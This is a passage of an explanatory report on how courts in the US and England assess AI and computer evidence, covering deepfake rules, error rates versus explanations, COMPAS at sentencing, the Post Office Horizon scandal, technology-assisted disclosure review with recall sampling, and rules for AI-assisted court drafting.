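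The committee has also held back a draft rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings, images or documents presented as real. Under the draft, a party alleging a deepfake would need some evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had dealt with such a challenge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta nevertheless warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for the courts.

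### Does a judge need an explanation or an error rate?

The draft note is meant to settle a disagreement among legal scholars. In *Machines Like Me* (2024), an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpted, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that a model's method must be transparent for its output to be admissible. They say an expert should be able to trace how the system reached its conclusion, and the explanation has to be faithful to what the system did, understandable to the listener and detailed enough to justify the output.

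One example is a program that learned to tell huskies from wolves. It appeared to work well, but it was relying on snow, which was common in the photographs of huskies. A test on similar photographs would have shown a low error rate. The program would have failed on a husky in a summer garden, and someone who knew how it worked could have predicted that.

In *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept good independent testing in place of a full explanation. They borrow a question from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Would you rather board a new aircraft that comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no guaranteed explanation?

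Most people would probably choose the second aircraft, but 100 safe flights are weaker evidence than they seem. An aircraft that crashed on 3% of its flights would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 safely. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 error-free trials. Feigenson and Carney found no tests of generative models that would satisfy *Daubert*, so in 2025 their approach would probably have excluded those models too.

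An error rate also has to come from cases like the one before the court. Suppose a network makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 test cases, an error rate of 5%. If 100 of those cases involve farmers and 30 of the mistakes are among them, the error rate is 30% for farmers and about 2% for everyone else, so a court deciding a farmer's case needs the 30% figure.

How much a model's output proves also depends on the task. If a face recognition program wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000, and the police compare one photograph with 200,000 faces, they should expect about 20 false matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and the program finds them, each match has only about a one in 21 chance of being the right person. The police therefore need other evidence before they arrest anyone. In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued the St. Louis police after they jailed him largely because of a mistaken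 face recognition match. The court let him proceed with his claim that the police department had failed to train its officers.

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which many federal judges consult, gained a chapter on AI in its fourth edition at the end of 2025. The manual is educational and does not bind judges, so they still have to decide how much explanation to require under Rule 702.

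For most models, a well-measured error rate is better evidence than an explanation, because jurors have no easy way to tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Requiring a complete explanation would also exclude large networks that are more accurate than the human experts who might replace them. Those experts can't fully explain their intuitions either, although under Rule 702 they are expected to show why their experience supports their conclusion.

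An explanation matters more when the tests do not resemble the case, or when nobody can find out the right answer. *Pickett* was a case of the second kind, because a DNA likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. The husky program shows why a judge should at least ask what a model relies on, even if its error rate is low.

### Risk scores at sentencing

Evidence rules are much looser when a judge chooses a sentence, so a score that would be inadmissible under Rule 702 can still influence how long someone spends in prison. Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

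Loomis argued that his sentence violated due process because the company kept its method secret, so he could not check the scores. He also objected that COMPAS used data about groups to assess him as an individual, and that it considered his gender.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his scores, even though he couldn't see how COMPAS weighed them. Such a check would have helped someone whose record wrongly included another person's conviction, but not someone whom the formula scored unfairly. A year later, the federal judge in the Houston teachers' case took the opposite view and let the teachers' claim continue because they could not recalculate their scores.

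The Wisconsin court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

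The limits are hard to apply because judges may still use the score to help decide whether someone can safely be supervised in the community, which is difficult to separate from deciding whether to imprison them. The warnings are accurate, but each judge must still work out how much to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. A validation study on Wisconsin offenders would have been more useful to a sentencing judge than another warning.

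### England's presumption and the Post Office

English courts start by assuming that a computer was working properly. A party that relies on a computer record has to prove that the system was reliable only if the other side produces some evidence that it was not.

Criminal cases used to follow a different rule, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly. The requirement was awkward for everyday records, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The courts then returned to an older presumption that mechanical instruments, such as clocks and traffic lights, are working properly. Faults in an accounting program can be harder to notice than a broken clock, because the program can work for years and still make rare errors that look like theft.

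In the same year, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible. It prosecuted more than 700 people between 1999 and 2015, often with little evidence beyond the computer's figures. Many went to prison or lost their homes.

Defendants needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. A branch manager could only say that the figures were wrong, which a guilty person might also say. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

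The presumption was only one cause. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. If it had handed over its records of known faults, defendants could have challenged the figures despite the presumption. The old law might not have protected them either, because Fujitsu's witnesses were willing to testify that Horizon worked. But the presumption allowed courts to convict people without anyone having to examine the system.

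In 2021, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of mostly computing experts proposed that a party relying on computer evidence should first disclose its log of known errors and any audits. If these revealed problems, that party would have to show that the problems had not affected the evidence. This puts the work on the organisation that holds the records. The burden is modest for a well-run system, because its operator should already have an error log.

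The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. Any replacement has to avoid the difficulty that led Parliament to repeal the old law, because prosecutors cannot bring a software engineer to prove every text message. The US committee faced a similar problem when it tried to exempt "simple scientific instruments". The case for keeping the presumption is particularly weak for learned models such as the lender's network. A network can run exactly as designed and still give the wrong answer, so evidence that the computer was working properly does not show that its output was right.

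English judges are also starting to ask more of experts who use AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports a judge's instruction that is in line with a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body.

### Questions for the party offering an output

A judge in any of these courts could ask the party that wants to use a model's output the following questions. Several come from the factors listed in the draft note to Rule 707.

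1. **What is the output meant to prove?** If it is only that the model produced a certain score, the judge needs a reliable record. If it is that the score is right, the judge should ask the remaining questions.
2. **Which model produced it, and can the other side reproduce it?** The party should identify the version, settings and full prompt. If repeated runs give different answers, it should say how different they are.
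3. **What information went in, and who checked it?** Someone should be able to trace each important input to its source.
4. **Was the model built for this task?** A score designed to help plan prisoners' rehabilitation may be a poor guide to how long a sentence should be.
5. **How often is it wrong in cases like this one?** The party should give the number of test cases, how the testers chose them, and separate results for relevant groups.
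6. **Who tested it?** A study by the developer is still evidence, but the judge should ask whether independent researchers could get access to the system and what they found.
7. **What does the model rely on, and how do you know?** A witness who offers an explanation should have tested it, for example by changing the inputs.
8. **What faults do you know about?** The party should produce its error log and explain why none of the faults affected this output.
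9. **What has the other side been able to examine?** Its lawyers need enough notice and access to run tests of their own.
10. **What other evidence points the same way?** In the Post Office cases, the missing money itself would have been a good place to start.

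## Meeting a court's practice directions on AI search and drafting

Lawyers may use AI in Applicant A's lawsuit even if neither side offers a model's output as evidence. The lender's lawyers might use one program to search the lender's files and another to help write its defence. The judge sees little of this work, so courts have rules about how parties should do it and what they must be ready to show afterwards.

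Suppose A and several thousand other refused applicants sue the lender in England, alleging that it knew Northgate Credit Bureau was confusing customers with similar names. Each side may have to search its records for relevant documents and give them to the other side, including those that damage its own case. English lawyers call this disclosure, and American lawyers call it discovery. The lender has 100,000 emails, reports and chat messages to search.

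### How a classifier ranks documents

Lawyers can train a program to recognise relevant documents by giving it examples, a method known as predictive coding or technology-assisted review. Matthews (2016), in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, described the process roughly like this:

1. The parties agree whose files and which dates to cover, and how accurate the final checks must be. Lawyers set aside documents with too little text for the software to analyse.
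2. A senior lawyer reads a sample (1,600 to 1,800 documents in that case) and marks each one as relevant or not.
3. The software looks for language and concepts that the relevant documents share, then scores all the others.
4. Lawyers review samples of the results without seeing what the software decided. A senior reviewer examines the disagreements and feeds the corrections back into the software.
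5. They repeat the fourth step until disagreements fall to the agreed level.

The scoring can work much like the lender's loan formula, but it uses words instead of missed payments. If the lawyer marked many documents containing "Northgate" and "wrong customer" as relevant, those words raise the score of any other document that contains them. Lawyers can read the documents in order of score, or choose a cut-off and discard everything below it. In a version called active learning, the software updates its ranking as the lawyers work.

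### Why the High Court accepted it

In *Pyrrho*, a company's former directors faced claims worth tens of millions of pounds over payments they had allegedly caused it to make. The company's backup tapes held more than 17.6 million files, or 3.1 million once duplicates were removed. Reading them all would have cost at least several million pounds. Estimates for predictive coding ranged from about £182,000 to £469,000, plus monthly hosting fees.

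Master Matthews, a judge who handled procedural matters, approved the method in February 2016. No rule prohibited it, and both sides had agreed to it. He also expected the software to apply one senior lawyer's view of relevance more consistently than dozens or hundreds of junior reviewers would. The trial was 16 months away, so the parties had time to try something else if the software failed.

He found no evidence that predictive coding was less accurate than manual review, and some evidence that it was better. He cited a 2015 Irish judgment, *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v Quinn*, which compared the two methods using results from a 2009 research conference. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant.

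| Method | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 59.3% | 31.7% |
| Technology-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% |

These figures are too old to show how well current software works, but they undermine the assumption that lawyers who read every document will find all the relevant ones. In *Quinn* the Irish judge approved the use of the software even though the parties had not agreed to it, on condition that the process was transparent enough. He said that each stage must be "capable of independent verification".

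American courts accepted predictive coding before the English High Court did. HSF Kramer's *Use of predictive coding for e-disclosure endorsed by English High Court* (2016) quotes a New York federal court as saying in 2015 that courts would let a party use the technology if it wanted to.

### What Practice Direction 57AD expects

The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD* has governed disclosure in most cases in England's Business and Property Courts since October 2022. When a case requires a search, the parties must discuss the use of software, including technology-assisted review, and try to agree on it. The judge can settle disagreements and order a party to use a particular tool or check its results by sampling.

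The parties record their plans in the Ministry of Justice's *Disclosure Review Document*. A party that decides against using such tools should explain why, particularly if it has more than 50,000 documents. With 100,000 documents, the lender would have to justify reading them all by hand. By contrast, the parties in *Pyrrho* sought permission in 2016 to avoid reading all of theirs by hand.

After the search, the lender must sign a Disclosure Certificate. If the search seems inadequate, the judge can order a wider one or require a witness statement explaining what the lender did.

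The Disclosure Review Working Group's *Review of Disclosure in the Business and Property Courts* (2026) reports a survey of 215 respondents on these rules. Only 19% thought the reforms had succeeded, and 67% said disclosure now took a larger share of a case's total costs. But 67% also opposed making technology-assisted review or AI compulsory above a certain number of documents. The group hopes to consult on a simpler system in late 2026 or early 2027.

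### Estimating what the search missed

Suppose the software flags 12,000 of the lender's 100,000 documents. Lawyers read all 12,000 and find 8,000 relevant, so precision is about 67%. They then read a random sample of 1,500 from the 88,000 documents the software discarded and find 15 relevant. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests the software missed about 880 relevant documents.

recall = relevant documents found ÷ (found + missed) = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 880) ≈ 90%

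Another random sample might have contained 10 or 20 relevant documents. Allowing for chance, the software probably missed between about 490 and 1,450 relevant documents, which gives a 95% range for recall of roughly 85% to 94%. If the lawyers instead read 6,000 discarded documents and again found 1% relevant, the range would narrow to about 88% to 92%.

The lender might prefer to report that 99% of the discarded documents were irrelevant, which is true but not very informative. If the software had found only 1,000 relevant documents and missed the same 880, that figure would still be 99%, but recall would be 53%.

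The opposing lawyers should also ask what happened before the software started. If the lender first used keywords to cut 400,000 documents to 100,000 and lost 2,000 relevant ones, the software's recall would still be 90%, but recall for the whole search would be about 74%.

### Accepting the number without understanding the model

A judge can check the recall estimate without knowing how the classifier works, because lawyers produce the estimate by reading documents. The lawyers could use the same calculation to test a search by 100 paralegals. Courts accepted such searches for years without asking how each paralegal reached a decision.

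The estimate depends on who decides what is relevant. Suppose the lender's lawyer treats only documents about named claimants as relevant and ignores general complaints about Northgate, so the software learns this narrow definition. If the same lawyer then checked a sample of the discarded documents, the complaints would again count as irrelevant, and the lender could report 90% recall after missing the most important evidence. To prevent this, the parties can agree on written criteria before training starts and have someone else read the sample.

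The claimants' lawyers would be the most motivated to read the discarded documents, but most of these have nothing to do with the case and some will be confidential. A neutral lawyer could read them instead, which would take 50 hours for 1,500 documents at two minutes each. In the Disclosure Review Working Group's survey, 68% of respondents saw a possible role for specialist disclosure judges or a supervising solicitor, although the judges who responded were less enthusiastic.

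Overall recall, like an overall error rate, can hide a weakness. Suppose that 7,800 of the relevant documents the software found were emails and 200 were chat messages, but 10 of the 15 it missed in the sample were chat messages. Its estimated recall would be 96% for emails and only 25% for chat messages. The estimate for chats is imprecise, with a range of about 16% to 42%, but even 42% would justify searching them separately.

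Sampling is a poor way to find one crucial document. If a single email proves that the lender knew about Northgate's mistakes, and the software discarded it, the sample of 1,500 has only a 1.7% chance of including it. The lender's lawyers should also ask staff what they remember and read the messages of the people who dealt with Northgate. The older rules that Master Matthews applied in *Pyrrho* similarly suggested reading some documents individually, such as important ones by key staff.

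### When a language model does the review

Lawyers can describe the dispute to a language model in a prompt instead of marking thousands of examples. The model then classifies each document and sometimes gives a reason. People test the prompt and check the results, but nobody has to read most of the documents.

The Ministry of Justice defines technology-assisted review as "all forms of document review" that technology carries out or assists, which is broad enough to include this. But the practice direction gives no specific guidance on prompts, and survey respondents wanted the group to clarify whether AI was covered and what validation it required.

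The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA), a professional body, has tried to fill the gap. ILTA's *GenAI Guide*, released in September 2025, acknowledges that lawyers may be able to judge a language model only by its inputs and outputs, because its makers often keep the design secret. The guide is voluntary. Its suggestions include:

- setting a failure threshold in advance, and switching to another method if the results fall short
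- sampling the discarded documents and calculating recall and precision
- checking the model's decisions without looking at summaries it wrote
- logging each prompt, the reason for any change, and the model's name and version

The lender could commit to a manual review if the lower end of the recall range fell below 80%. It would also need a fresh sample for the final test, because if its lawyers tried 20 prompts on the same 300 documents and kept the best one, that prompt's score on those documents would probably be too high. The lawyers could rerun the prompt each week on 500 documents whose correct classification they already know, to notice if the vendor has replaced the model.

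The leading English ruling leaves most of these choices to the lawyers. In the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025), the claimant represents about 46.6 million Facebook users and puts their losses at around £3 billion. Burges Salmon's *The use of AI in disclosure* reports that the tribunal heard expert evidence on classifiers and language models but was "not willing to be prescriptive" about which to use. The tribunal made a Designated Solicitor responsible for the choice. At a hearing on 16 December 2025, the tribunal's chair said that he had to trust the solicitor to take whichever course they saw fit.

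Leaving the choice of tool to the solicitor is sensible, because a tool named by a judge in 2025 might be obsolete by the trial in 2027. But trusting the solicitor does not check the result. The tribunal's general rule requires the party giving disclosure to specify what search it made, and a good description would include the sample and the recall estimate.

Parties may also disagree about whether they have to reveal their prompts. A prompt can show where a lawyer thinks a case is weak. According to the National Law Review, courts may have to decide when prompts are privileged, meaning a party can keep them secret. If the lender keeps its prompts secret, the claimants can still ask for the results of the sample.

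In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council said it knew of no such disputes that had needed a court's intervention. In the Law Gazette, Shahid quotes a lawyer at Hogan Lovells who says firms already cite ILTA's guide in letters to justify their methods. A lawyer at a five-partner firm told her that the firm uses AI tools even in cases with fewer than 5,000 documents. In a case that small, a sample of 1,500 would be almost a third of the documents, so reading everything might be simpler.

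### Three approaches to drafting

A lawyer who uses AI to draft a document can introduce invented cases or change what a witness said. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report of 17 February 2026, proposes different rules for different documents. Its proposals would not require anyone to declare spell-checking, transcription or similar help.

The report contrasts its proposals with stricter rules elsewhere. One is a practice note from the Supreme Court of New South Wales, which *A survey of guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence* dates to 28 January 2025. Another is an order of 15 May 2025 by José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, for cases assigned to him.

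| Rule | Pleadings and written arguments | Witness statements |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Justice Council (proposed) | Name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility; no AI declaration | For trial, the lawyer declares that AI did not generate or alter the content |
| New South Wales | In written arguments prepared with AI, the author verifies that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant | State that AI did not generate the content |
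| Judge Arteaga | If generative AI helped, name the tool, explain how it was used, identify the passages and certify every citation | The same, for any paper filed with the court |

The Civil Justice Council treats pleadings and witness statements differently because they contain different people's words. A pleading sets out a party's case, and the lawyer who signs it already has a professional duty not to mislead the court. A witness statement is evidence, and English rules require it to be in the witness's own words as far as practicable.

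The Council would let experts use AI in their reports if they name the tools and explain how they used them. It cites a survey of 525 experts, 20% of whom had used AI in their work as witnesses. Unlike Judge Arteaga's order, the Council's proposals do not cover people without lawyers.

The Council's main argument against declarations in pleadings is that AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so lawyers will soon find it hard to say where they used it. If nearly every document carries the same declaration, judges will learn nothing from it. The Council also worries that naming the tool could seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. However, when AI-written passages are identified, as Judge Arteaga requires, the other side knows where to look first.

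These proposals may change. Weightmans expected a final report later in 2026 (*Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*, 2026), but in early December the Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report.

### When a signature can be checked

A certificate that every citation is accurate is easy to test. If the lender's written argument cites 20 cases, the claimants' lawyers can look them all up in an afternoon, and a lawyer who signed without checking is likely to be caught. English judges can respond with anything from public criticism or a costs order to contempt proceedings. The lender's lawyers can protect themselves by keeping a list of the cases, with the paragraph that supports each point and the name of the person who read it. Confirming that a case exists is not enough, because a language model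 can also cite a real case for a point the case does not support.

A declaration that AI did not alter a witness's evidence is much harder to test. Suppose a witness tells a solicitor, "I think I told them the account wasn't mine." The solicitor asks a chatbot to tidy the notes, and the statement reads, "I informed the lender that the account was not mine." The witness might sign it without noticing that the doubt has gone, and the solicitor might sign the declaration thinking that the chatbot had only corrected the grammar.

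The finished statement would not reveal the change, but a recording of the interview would, because anyone could compare the two sentences. The Civil Justice Council recognises that statements prepared with AI could be misleading unless lawyers have to keep notes or recordings of interviews, but it proposes only the declaration. Without those records, the signature doesn't show that the words are A's. It shows that someone was willing to sign, and gives the court a reason to punish them if the truth comes out some other way. Solicitors could solve this by keeping the recording, the transcript and every draft, even if the final rules do not require it.

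The lender's Disclosure Certificate has a similar limit. Its signatory must state that the lender has disclosed all "known adverse documents", meaning documents that harm its case and that it is aware of without searching further. The company counts as aware if anyone responsible for the events or the lawsuit is aware. The statement could therefore be true even if the software discarded the crucial email about Northgate, provided that a junior analyst with no such responsibility wrote it. An honest mistake doesn't expose the signatory to contempt either, because the Ministry of Justice's rule applies only to people who sign a false certificate without an honest belief in its truth. To find out whether the search was any good, the claimants have to ask for the sample of 1,500 documents and ask who read it and what they counted as relevant.
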